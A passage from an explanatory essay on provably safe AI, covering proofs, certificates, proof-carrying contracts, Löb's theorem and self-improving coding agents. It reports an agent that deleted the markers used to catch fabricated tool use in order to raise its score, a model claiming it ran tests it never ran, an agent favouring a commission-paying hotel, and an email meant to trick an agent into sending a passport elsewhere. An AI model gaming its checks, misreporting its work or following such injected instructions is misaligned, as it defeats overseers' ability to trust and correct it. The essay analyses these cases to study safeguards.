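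Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 meters per second and can stop in one second, over a distance of 1 meter. In the world model, people walk at no more than 2 meters per second and the sensors detect everyone nearby. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. It can't rule out all contact, because a person might walk into the robot while it is standing still. The engineers program the robot to brake whenever someone comes within 3 meters. While it stops, it covers 1 meter and the person at most 2, so they can't meet before it has stopped. Under these assumptions, this proves that the robot meets the specification on every possible path through the warehouse.

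Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful AI. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory has since cut the collapse rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for understanding what one builds but a weaker one for demanding proof, since bridge builders got most of that improvement from approximate models and safety margins.

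### The only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. No system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do what is provably impossible. They think a hostile AGI will very likely find and exploit a weakness in any system that has no proof of safety. They want computer chips that run only programs with a proof of compliance, and similar controls on drones, laboratories and chip factories.

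Tegmark and Omohundro infer too quickly that a system is unsafe if it hasn't been proved safe. An attacker needs an actual weakness, and a system may have none even if nobody can prove it. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one where people have very good reason to expect safety. But proof isn't the only possible source of such reasons, and a proof rules out only the attacks described by the model it uses. For example, even if a program is proved never to reveal a password, an attacker can still watch the user type it.

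### When the world model is wrong

The robot's proof assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second. If a child runs toward it at 4 meters per second, the robot will still be moving at about 0.9 meters per second when they collide. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about speed is false in this case.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model therefore only replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model is accurate. He would rather people spent their time working out directly what could go wrong. He also criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should operate only with a proof of safety. Predicting whether an arbitrary piece of DNA could harm people is far beyond current biology, and he compares the gap to a thousand years of progress.

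One reply is to prove something more modest. A board of biologists could approve a list of sequences, and engineers could then try to prove that the machine makes nothing else. This proof requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. The judgment that the listed sequences are harmless would still rest on ordinary scientific evidence, and researchers would have to wait for approval before making a new sequence. Someone would also have to make sure that the laboratory machine matches the one in the proof. This approach can still be useful because experts can examine an assumption such as "nobody here moves faster than 2 meters per second" much more easily than the inside of a large network.

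### Specifying harm

The robot's specification also has a gap. It would allow the robot to stop in front of a fire exit and stay there, and a robot that never moved would meet it. Engineers can add requirements, but only those they think of.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or using several specifications at once, perhaps learned from data. Learning a specification brings back some of the original difficulty, because people need grounds for trusting it.

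Tegmark and Omohundro would keep people in charge of writing specifications, with help from AI. They recommend starting with easier problems, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Such a proof would be valuable because it would rule out software errors that many attacks exploit. But a thief could still log in with a stolen password without violating the specification.

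### Verifying the gate instead of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro have an answer to the objection that large networks are too big to verify. They don't propose to verify them, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy. One alternative is for a network to write ordinary software, together with a proof that the software meets its specification. Another is to put a verified check between the network and the world, which blocks any action that lacks a proof of safety. (Whether every action could carry its own proof is a further question.)

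In the warehouse, a very large network could plan the robot's route while a few lines of verified code applied the brakes. The network's size wouldn't affect the proof, which would hold even if the network planned a route to hit someone, as long as the network couldn't interfere with the brakes or sensors.

A gate that blocks bad actions works well when checking an action is much easier than choosing it. It doesn't help much with a system like IDx-DR, because a gate that blocked wrong diagnoses would itself need to recognize diabetic retinopathy. Nor does it help much with a chatbot's medical advice, because the harm depends on what the words mean and who reads them.

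Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that it can replace machine learning on the tasks where learning works best. Companies would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone would still have to deal with the risks. Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into verified code will grow as networks become more intelligent.

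### Safe, trusted and general

Even with unlimited computing power, there are limits to what a system that never makes a mistake can do. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

- **Safe:** it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that it is safe, whether because of a proof, tests or both.
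- **AGI:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts work by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing from the 1930s. In its simplest form, it concerns a system A that judges whether computer programs always stop, and a program G that works as follows:

1. Ask A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", run forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

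If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. A safe system therefore never answers "yes", so G always stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G stops. But A can never give that answer, so it fails to solve a problem that a human can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers.

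The theorem is a weak practical objection to guaranteed safe AI. G is a trick question built around A, and people can face such questions too. If someone asks Tom "Will you answer no to this question?", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. If he stays silent, a bystander can truthfully say that he didn't answer no. A different AI system could also solve G. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result allows for systems that are safe, trusted and general in looser senses that may be good enough in practice. The theorem does rule out a system that everyone rightly believes to be infallible and that can also solve every problem people can.

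### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, formal verification was rare because finding proofs took so much work. People have written and verified an entire operating system kernel, seL4, but Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort gargantuan. AI is making proofs easier to find. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that in one year, AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68 to 96 percent. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

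In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean that a computer can check. The Lean version was finished one day after the original.

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because the proof can be checked separately. Finding a proof can mean searching through a vast number of possibilities, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows the rules. Tegmark says a checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in full. A 27 percent success rate therefore wastes time but doesn't make the result less safe, because the checker rejects the failures. Tools that give only a verdict lack this advantage. For example, users who rely on the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition have to trust the whole program,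 which was mostly the work of Anthropic's Claude, directed by two researchers over two months.

Checking a proof doesn't show whether the specification is right. Mathematicians had stated the local smoothing conjecture precisely decades before anyone proved it, but most decisions about people have no equally precise statement of what would make them correct. Suppose a hospital wants verified software to rank patients who need a kidney, and specifies only that every patient must get a different rank and that the program must never read a patient's race. An AI could quickly write a program that ranks the patients alphabetically and prove that it meets the specification. The ranking would not depend on how sick the patients are, and since surnames are often linked to ethnic origin, it could still favor some groups.

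Proofs that take little effort to produce can help people notice such mistakes. The hospital could ask the AI for the worst program that meets the specification, see that it ranks patients alphabetically, and add a requirement about medical need. It could repeat this many times. Failed proofs about ACAS Xu similarly exposed a requirement that didn't fit what the engineers wanted. But someone at the hospital still has to recognize that an alphabetical ranking is bad, and decide how to weigh a patient's need against the chance of surviving the operation.

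## Could every verdict or action be required to carry its own proof?

Proving something about a whole large network is very hard, so a regulator could instead require a certificate with each output. A certificate is a record of grounds, such as a proof, that someone else can check. A system that couldn't produce one would have to withhold its verdict or not act.

### No certificate, no verdict

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes such a rule for verdicts that could affect public debate or someone's health, liberty or legal status. Under this rule, an AI system may assert or deny a claim only with a certificate that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". Citizens need not check the certificates themselves, since auditors can do it for them.

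The idea comes from intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that L. E. J. Brouwer founded in the early 20th century. In ordinary logic, either the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimals of π or it doesn't, whether or not anyone can prove which. Brouwer rejected this. He held that a mathematical statement becomes true when someone proves it and false when someone refutes it, and that until then it is neither. An intuitionist may therefore assert "A or B" only if she can prove A or can prove B.

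Jülich borrows only the rule about assertion from this view of truth, which is that nobody should assert a claim unless they can show the grounds for it. He doesn't extend the view itself to everyday facts. A minister either took bribes or didn't, regardless of what anyone can prove.

His example is an imaginary chatbot called Tooth Social. Citizens ask it whether an energy minister was seriously corrupt when he leased out the country's oil reserves. The chatbot scores the public evidence from 0 to 1, and the responsible authorities have decided that a score of 0.7 is enough to make the accusation. The chatbot doesn't know the score exactly, but it can calculate a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Its answer is

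- Asserted if l ≥ 0.7,
- Denied if u < 0.7,
- Undetermined in every other case.

| Public evidence | Range of the score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports and leaked documents | 0.42–0.81 | Undetermined |
| The same, plus an official inquiry that finds he took payments | 0.76–0.84 | Asserted |
| The same, plus an inquiry and court proceedings that clear him | 0.12–0.29 | Denied |

Tooth Social has to explain why it can't answer from the early evidence, so that people know what would have to change. The public record may be too thin, the question or its sources may fall outside what the system is permitted to judge, the calculated range may include the threshold, or the system may have run out of computing time. An ordinary chatbot might turn the same evidence into a single score of 0.73 and reply that the minister is probably corrupt.

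More computation can't reverse an answer of "Asserted" or "Denied" while the evidence stays the same, because it only narrows the range within its existing bounds, but new evidence can. Every answer therefore has to include its date and the standard behind it.

"Denied" is easy to misread. The verdict is reasonable in Jülich's example, where the evidence clears the minister, but the formula would also return it for a range of 0.60 to 0.69. Such a range shows only that support for the accusation falls short of 0.7. In a clinic where 19.4 percent of patients have retinopathy, a patient whom IDx-DR flags has a 69 percent chance of being ill. A system that used this figure as its score would return "Denied". A separate, lower threshold for denials, such as 0.3, would avoid the problem.

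### Why a system can't always answer yes or no

Jülich supports the rule with a short proof. Suppose a system answers every question of some type with "yes" or "no" and attaches a certificate, and a checker accepts a certificate only when the answer is right. Then running the system, checking the certificate and reading the answer is a complete method for deciding any question of that type.

Where no method can settle every case, a system that always answers must sometimes answer without a valid proof. Turing proved, for example, that no method can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. A system that always answered "yes" or "no" to that question would sometimes be guessing, however good its guesses were.

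The lemma is correct, and Jülich calls it elementary, but it matters less for ordinary software than it may seem. A computer stores a score as a definite number, and anyone can check whether 0.73 is at least 0.7. If a certificate only had to settle that comparison, the calculation itself would be enough and the system would never answer "Undetermined". Jülich replies that high-stakes uses should require a stronger certificate, for instance one showing that the answer would survive rounding errors or small changes to the input. How often a system answers "Undetermined" therefore depends on what people decide it must certify.

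### Other ways of withholding an answer

Many systems already decline to answer when their confidence is low. A designer might let a program answer only when it is at least 95 percent confident. Raising that threshold to 99 percent would reduce errors, but the program would also answer less often. Jülich says that "Undetermined" differs from an adjustable threshold because, once people have fixed the standard of evidence, the range of permitted questions and the computing budget, the system must withhold its answer whenever it finds no certificate.

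But he admits that a company could control how often this happens by changing those conditions, for example by excluding difficult questions or accepting weaker certificates. He therefore wants outsiders to audit the conditions and any changes to them. The main practical difference from a confidence cutoff is that the settings would be public.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a clinic has 999 past cases with known diagnoses. It measures how badly the correct diagnosis fitted the model's output in each case, then finds the level of misfit that 900 of the cases don't exceed. For a new patient, the method returns every diagnosis whose misfit doesn't exceed that level. If the new patient comes from the same population as the past cases, the set has at least a 90 percent chance of including the correct diagnosis.

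This guarantee holds only on average, and it may not hold for the answers people care about most. Suppose that for 800 of 1,000 new patients the method returns both "disease" and "no disease", a set that must include the truth. For the other 200 it returns a single answer, which is right for 100 of them. The sets include the truth for 90 percent of all patients, as guaranteed, but the single answers are right only half the time.

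Jülich similarly objects that such guarantees usually apply to a class of cases and don't settle when a system may assert a particular claim. Yet he allows conformal prediction as an ingredient of certificates, and suggests that it could produce Tooth Social's range of 0.42 to 0.81. He needs something like it because strict mathematical limits become too wide to be useful in large language models. Such a certificate would document how often a method succeeds. That is useful, but it raises the reference class problem again and is far from a proof about the minister.

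He acknowledges other limits too. Calculating ranges takes extra computing, and the rule is too slow for uses like automatic braking. A system that follows it will often withhold an answer that an ordinary model would give with confidence, and frustrated users may go back to the ordinary model. People who are poorly represented in the training data may get "Undetermined" more often, so he wants institutions to track the answers by group. Many institutions lack the expertise to run such a scheme. A certificate also doesn't show that the training data were fair or that 0.7 was the right threshold, which he leaves to legal and democratic decisions.

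### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying contracts

The idea of attaching a proof to an action is older. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program includes a proof that the program is safe to run. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier.

This works because checking a proof is easier than finding one, and whoever supplies the proof has to find it. Someone who looks for the prime factors of 8,051 by trying each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but a simple checker can verify a proof of a particular one.

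Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply this idea to AI agents that make bookings and payments for people. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's AI agent does the work, and the family can't inspect it. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language, with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

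- The agent commits no more than €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the two sides agree to accept the verdict of an appointed expert, here an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photographs and reviews. The agency gets a further €300 once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

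The agent must attach a proof to every request to use a tool, such as the one for booking rooms. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

Let s be the state of affairs when the action starts, as the contract's records describe it. Let C(s) mean that s satisfies all the clauses, and D(s, s′) that the action could pass through state s′, according to a description of the tool that both sides have accepted. The agent has to prove the following for every s that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see:

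there is some s′ with D(s, s′), and C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(s, s′).

The clauses must therefore hold throughout the action, even while a payment is half finished. Some s′ must also exist, because if the description didn't cover an action, it would list no outcomes, and it would be trivially true that every listed outcome satisfies the clauses.

Suppose the agent has already committed c euros and wants to book a room that costs a euros, including all fees. The total can't rise above c + a during the booking, so the agent has to prove that c + a ≤ 2,000. It also has to prove that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7. The table shows some of its requests.

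| Request | What the agent must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere for €260 | 0 + 260 ≤ 2,000, and a rating of at least 7 | Refused, because the hotel has no rating |
| Book the Hotel Aurora for €900 | 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000, and a rating of at least 7 | Accepted, because the rating is 8 |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | The recipient is the consulate | Refused |
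| Collect the €300 | Three nights booked and a visa granted | Refused until the visa arrives |

The agent tried the Belvedere first because the hotel pays the agency a commission. After the refusal it asked the expert for a rating and got a 5. It asked again to try to get a better one, but the system returned the recorded 5. The email with the false address was an attempt to trick the agent into giving away the passport. The Airlock didn't need to detect the commission or the trick, because no valid proof existed for either action.

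The clauses limit the agency's conflict of interest but don't remove it. If the Belvedere had scored 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission and ignored a cheaper hotel with a 9. The agent can also follow every clause and still fail. If it spends €900 on each of the first two nights, it has only €200 left for the third and may not find a room at that price.

An ordinary program could have made the decisions in the table by looking up a rating and adding two numbers. Requiring a proof is more useful when no simple rule can determine in advance which actions are safe, perhaps because the agent has incomplete information or because prices may change while it prepares its request. The agent can then construct an argument for the one action it proposes, and nobody has to write a rule covering every possible action.

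### What the guarantee assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for as long as the contract runs, even if the agent is malicious, and they have checked the proofs in Lean. The theorem still depends on some assumptions.

| Assumption | How it might fail on the trip |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false claim about the budget through |
| The Airlock works as designed, and the agent can act only through it | The agent sends the passport by another route |
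| The tool descriptions cover everything that can happen | A hotel adds a fee that the description ruled out |
| The contract starts within its clauses, and an automatic routine keeps it there between the agent's actions | A late charge breaks the budget while the agent is idle |
| The records match the world | The records show a room that the hotel has canceled |
| The clauses and the goal express what the two sides want | The family gets three nights in three different cities |

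Whether the records match the world depends on what they mean. After a cancellation, the record "the hotel confirmed the booking on Monday" is still true, but "the family has a room" is false. The three cities illustrate the specification problem, because the formal goal includes nights and hotels but not where the hotels are.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties go through the assumptions before signing. They can prove an assumption, monitor it, make a named party responsible for it, or knowingly accept the risk. A payment company might agree to cover any overcharge. Like the promise from the maker of IDx-DR, this settles who pays for a mistake, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it can't replace evidence that the company keeps to its limits.

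They haven't yet tested whether agents can find the proofs in time and complete useful work at a reasonable cost. They want such tests to count unfinished tasks as well as violations, because a system could avoid all violations by refusing every action.

### The edited passport form

A certificate that was sound when issued can become useless if the thing it certifies changes. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record stays in the agent's notes and is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify acting on the new one. The title is the caption of René Magritte's painting of a pipe, "This is not a pipe", and the same distinction applies between a draft and a message about it.

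Alglave and Cousot separate the question of whether a claim is reliable from a second question that the old message makes easy to confuse with it. For a claim to be reliable, the message must assert it, and both the accepted rules of the subject and the agent's sources must support it without also supporting its opposite. The sources must support this particular claim, not just a similar one, and nothing in the agent's notes may contradict the message.

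The other question is whether the agent may act on the claim. This also requires that no later event has invalidated the evidence, that the agent has authority to take the action, and that the rules permit the action's effect. The table applies these conditions to marking Oma's current draft as ready.

| Condition | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| There is support for the claim that this draft is ready | Yes | No |
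| The evidence is current | Yes | No, the edit invalidated the form check |
| Oma has confirmed this draft | Yes | No, only the old one |
| The rules permit the effect | Yes | Yes |

The agent therefore has to check the new draft and ask Oma to confirm it. Even then it isn't allowed to submit the application, because only Oma can permit that, whether or not the check succeeds. Similarly, Brown's surgeon has to check the notes even when she knows which kidney to remove.

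Suppose instead that Oma edits the draft before the agent marks it as ready, and the agent doesn't notice. The agent's notes look the same as if she had changed nothing. Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard that never accepts a wrong action must refuse whenever the action would be wrong in any situation consistent with its observations. A safeguard that relies only on these notes would therefore have to refuse even when Oma hasn't touched the draft. To avoid needless refusals, it needs an observation that distinguishes the two situations, such as the draft's current version number.

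Agents also lose information when they summarize. If the app stores a clear scan and a blurred scan as the same small thumbnail, nobody can later tell from it whether the passport number was readable. Alglave and Cousot show how to construct the most compact representation that still gives the right answer about a chosen list of claims. A computer can find this representation quickly if every rule has a single premise, but with two premises per rule, no known fast method can always decide even whether two particular items are safe to merge.

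The app's designers have to supply the rules for passports, the meaning of each message, and a list of which events invalidate which evidence. Alglave and Cousot don't claim to check any of this. The list of invalidating events could be very hard to write for an agent with a wide range of tasks. A safeguard of this kind would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from attacking real systems only if someone had specified beforehand what would count as evidence that a system was real.

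### What people still have to decide

The three proposals can work together. The records in a proof-carrying contract can include past events, so a contract for Oma's agent could require that the current version of the draft has passed a check. The Airlock would then refuse to submit the edited form. But whoever writes the contract has to think of this requirement, and Alglave and Cousot's conditions are a useful list of what to include.

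With such safeguards, a machine could settle whether an agent stayed within its budget and checked the right draft, and whether the evidence reached the agreed threshold. Anyone contesting a decision would have a specific record to examine. The rule about verdicts would also stop some bad claims. For example, an employer might use software that predicts how long people stay in a job. Unless the employer could choose a very weak standard of evidence, the software would have to answer "Undetermined" when asked to certify that an applicant lacks diligence.

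Whoever sets the threshold, writes the contract or appoints the expert must still make other judgments. Suppose a clinic's booking software must prove that IDx-DR returned "refer" before it makes an appointment with a specialist. A checker could verify this instantly, but the proof would show only what IDx-DR returned, not whether the patient is ill. Experts can also be fooled. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a hotel could write its description to win a high rating, and they recommend testing experts on borderline and deliberately misleading cases.

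A regulator would also have to choose which claim needs the certificate. In the clinic where only a third of flagged patients have retinopathy, no honest certificate could show that a particular flagged patient has it. To justify a referral, the doctor needs grounds only for believing that the patient's risk is high enough, so requiring proof of the diagnosis would block good referrals.

Some decisions are poorly suited to certificates of any kind. A hospital's software could prove that it ranked a patient according to the hospital's formula for allocating kidneys, but not that the formula is fair. To prove that its medical advice was safe, a chatbot would need a description of everything a reader might do with the advice. That description would include harmful outcomes, so the chatbot could never complete the proof.

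Contracts also mainly protect the people who sign them. An employer and a software company could agree on a hiring rule without consulting applicants, and require a proof that every rejection follows it. Ciliberto and colleagues recognize that enforceable agreements can harm outsiders, and leave other institutions to decide which agreements to allow.

The travel contract also has a safe way to stop, since the Airlock can end it and return the €300. A machine that controls a patient's breathing has no equivalent. If a clause requires the patient's oxygen to stay above a certain level, refusing to act for lack of a proof could break that clause. Unless an automatic routine can keep the patient safe in the meantime, the theorem's assumptions fail and its guarantee no longer applies.

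## What is lost when action must wait for proof?

A machine that controls a patient's breathing can't stop while its software searches for a proof. Many other systems can wait, but if the action would have been good, its benefit is delayed or lost. The simplest example of this loss is an imaginary machine that may not change itself without proof.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot. Another part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function. The utility function is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.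 The search works as follows:

1. Generate a possible rewrite and a possible proof.
2. Check whether the proof establishes that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If it does, make the rewrite. If not, keep the code and go on searching.

Leaving the code as it is includes any better rewrite the unchanged machine might find later, so a successful proof also shows that waiting for such a rewrite isn't worthwhile. The proof must account for every later rewrite that this one makes possible. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the existing one.

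The machine only has to prove that a rewrite has higher expected utility, not that it will turn out well. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot whose goal is to avoid hunger. It is 8:00 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The robot should be able to prove quite easily that leaving now is better than first working out the ideal route.

### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Most useful proofs would take far longer to find. The machine initially searches by running programs that generate proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of its time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of that time. A proof that this program could produce in one second might therefore take the search about 10²⁰ seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows no faster than necessary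 as problems get harder, but that result ignores constant factors like this one. The machine could rewrite its search to make it faster, but only after finding a proof that the new search is better.

The machine also needs axioms that describe its situation well enough. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that writes software. A new testing tool seems likely to help the agent, but may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's language model was trained and on the tasks the agent gets, and nobody has axioms for those.

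Finally, any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Gödel showed, so the machine will ignore a useful rewrite if its formal system can't prove that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits. That is true when they look for proofs, but an engineer who can't prove that a tool is useful can still try it.

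### Can a system trust its successor?

A machine that repeatedly rewrites itself has to trust its later versions, and Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this difficult. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T also proves P.

The proof uses a statement S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Gödel's methods show how to construct one.

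1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too. T can also confirm that S is provable by checking the proof, so P is provable. This whole argument can be carried out in T, so T proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
2. By assumption, T proves "if P is provable, then P". Together with step 1, this gives "if S is provable, then P".
3. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
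4. T can check this proof, so it also proves "S is provable". With step 2, this gives P.

T can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, like a pattern of repeating tiles. Suppose a robot acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering a faster version of its software that follows the same rule. The robot can't check every future action of the new version, because these depend on what the new version will see and on proofs that nobody has found yet. It needs a general argument:

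1. The new version will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the new version's actions will be safe.

People who trust T will accept this argument, but the robot can't prove the second step in T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) conclude that a Gödel machine might never rewrite its code, because it can't prove that its system of logic is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, a machine that left its code alone could accept a faulty proof of anything, and might happen to choose the best possible action as a result. Because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that a rewrite would be better. Schmidhuber's theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available could still be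 true even if the machine never makes one.

One way around the obstacle is to give each version of the agent a weaker system of logic than the one before. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each later system add the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. Fallenstein and Soares prefer an infinite sequence of systems, in which each can prove that claims of a certain form are true if the next system proves them. One such claim is that, for every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by t.

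Too much trust is also dangerous. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have proof that a later version will, and concludes that it can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

Despite this obstacle, a system can prove particular facts about its successor, for example that a rewritten sorting routine gives the same results as the old one. People can also keep the proof checker outside the system, as in the travel contract, so that the agent never has to approve a new one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents of this kind would not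 want to modify themselves. But one proof assumes that the agent already believes its decisions are good, an assumption they call unjustifiable. Fallenstein and Soares also note that an earlier probabilistic system had almost the same button problem.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of an existing language model and code that directs the model's work. The model stays fixed while the agents rewrite the code. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes a version of itself with that feature. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

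Each run lasted 80 rounds and used one of two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench or Polyglot. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, including in tests where the researchers ran the final code with a different model or on different tasks.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0 | 59.5 |
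| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The last four rows suggest that the changes were mostly real improvements, not tricks that worked for only one model or one set of tasks. The changes included a better editing tool and the practice of making several attempts and choosing the best.

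Requiring proof would have prevented these gains, and requiring every change to raise the score might have too. In the history of the best SWE-bench agent, the new versions at rounds 4 and 56 did worse than their parents but led to better versions later. The archive let the system learn from inferior versions without anyone having to use them for real work.

### When the system games its test

The researchers also used the system to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes made up tool use. In one case it wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the code added markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output.

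One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still make things up, but the check no longer detected it. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

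This is a good reason to distrust test scores, but a proof about the score would not have helped. The cheating agent did score higher, so a proof that it would score higher could have been valid. Schmidhuber's machine has the same weakness if its utility function rewards the wrong thing. It would not swap that function for an easier one, but nothing would lead it to correct the function either.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. The agents could not alter the method for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Later systems have varied the design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by both its own score and its descendants' performance. Under certain assumptions, a perfect measure of this kind would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. According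 to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents lets agents also edit the procedure for making improvements.

### Statistical certificates

A statistical test is stricter than a simple comparison of scores but weaker than a proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that may change itself only when fresh test results show with enough confidence that the new version is better. An ordinary test with a 5 percent error rate is too weak for a system that tries many changes. If it tried 40 useless changes, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent.

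They therefore divide a total allowance for error, δ, among all the tests. The kth test may use

δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these amounts never add up to more than δ. With δ at 5 percent, the first test has an error rate of 2.5 percent and the fortieth about 0.003 percent. If the assumptions about sampling hold, the system has at most a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, however many changes it tries.

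Waiting for proof requires more testing. Suppose a change raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, and the designers want a 90 percent chance of accepting it. Under one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 9,500 comparisons are enough for the first test and about 18,000 for the fortieth. Other tests may need fewer. Zhang and colleagues tried each SWE-bench agent on at most 200 tasks.

Loose tests lead to mistakes too. Wu and colleagues simulated a system that adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5 percent of runs, it accepted at least one change that was no improvement.

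Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that limiting the chance of even one mistake blocks too many good changes. They instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, with the option of tolerating small losses. When they accepted every change with a higher test score, 45.59 percent of the accepted changes were actually inferior. Their method cut this to 2.78 percent and achieved the largest final gain, an average of 24.84 percentage points. In this experiment, requiring more evidence prevented mistakes without sacrificing progress, but stricter statistical methods gained less.

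These guarantees are weaker than Schmidhuber's, because they cover one measure on one kind of task and don't compare all the futures that might follow. They also require a checker that the system can't rewrite. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an old version after a mistake doesn't recover the resources spent or the opportunities missed.

### The cost of delay

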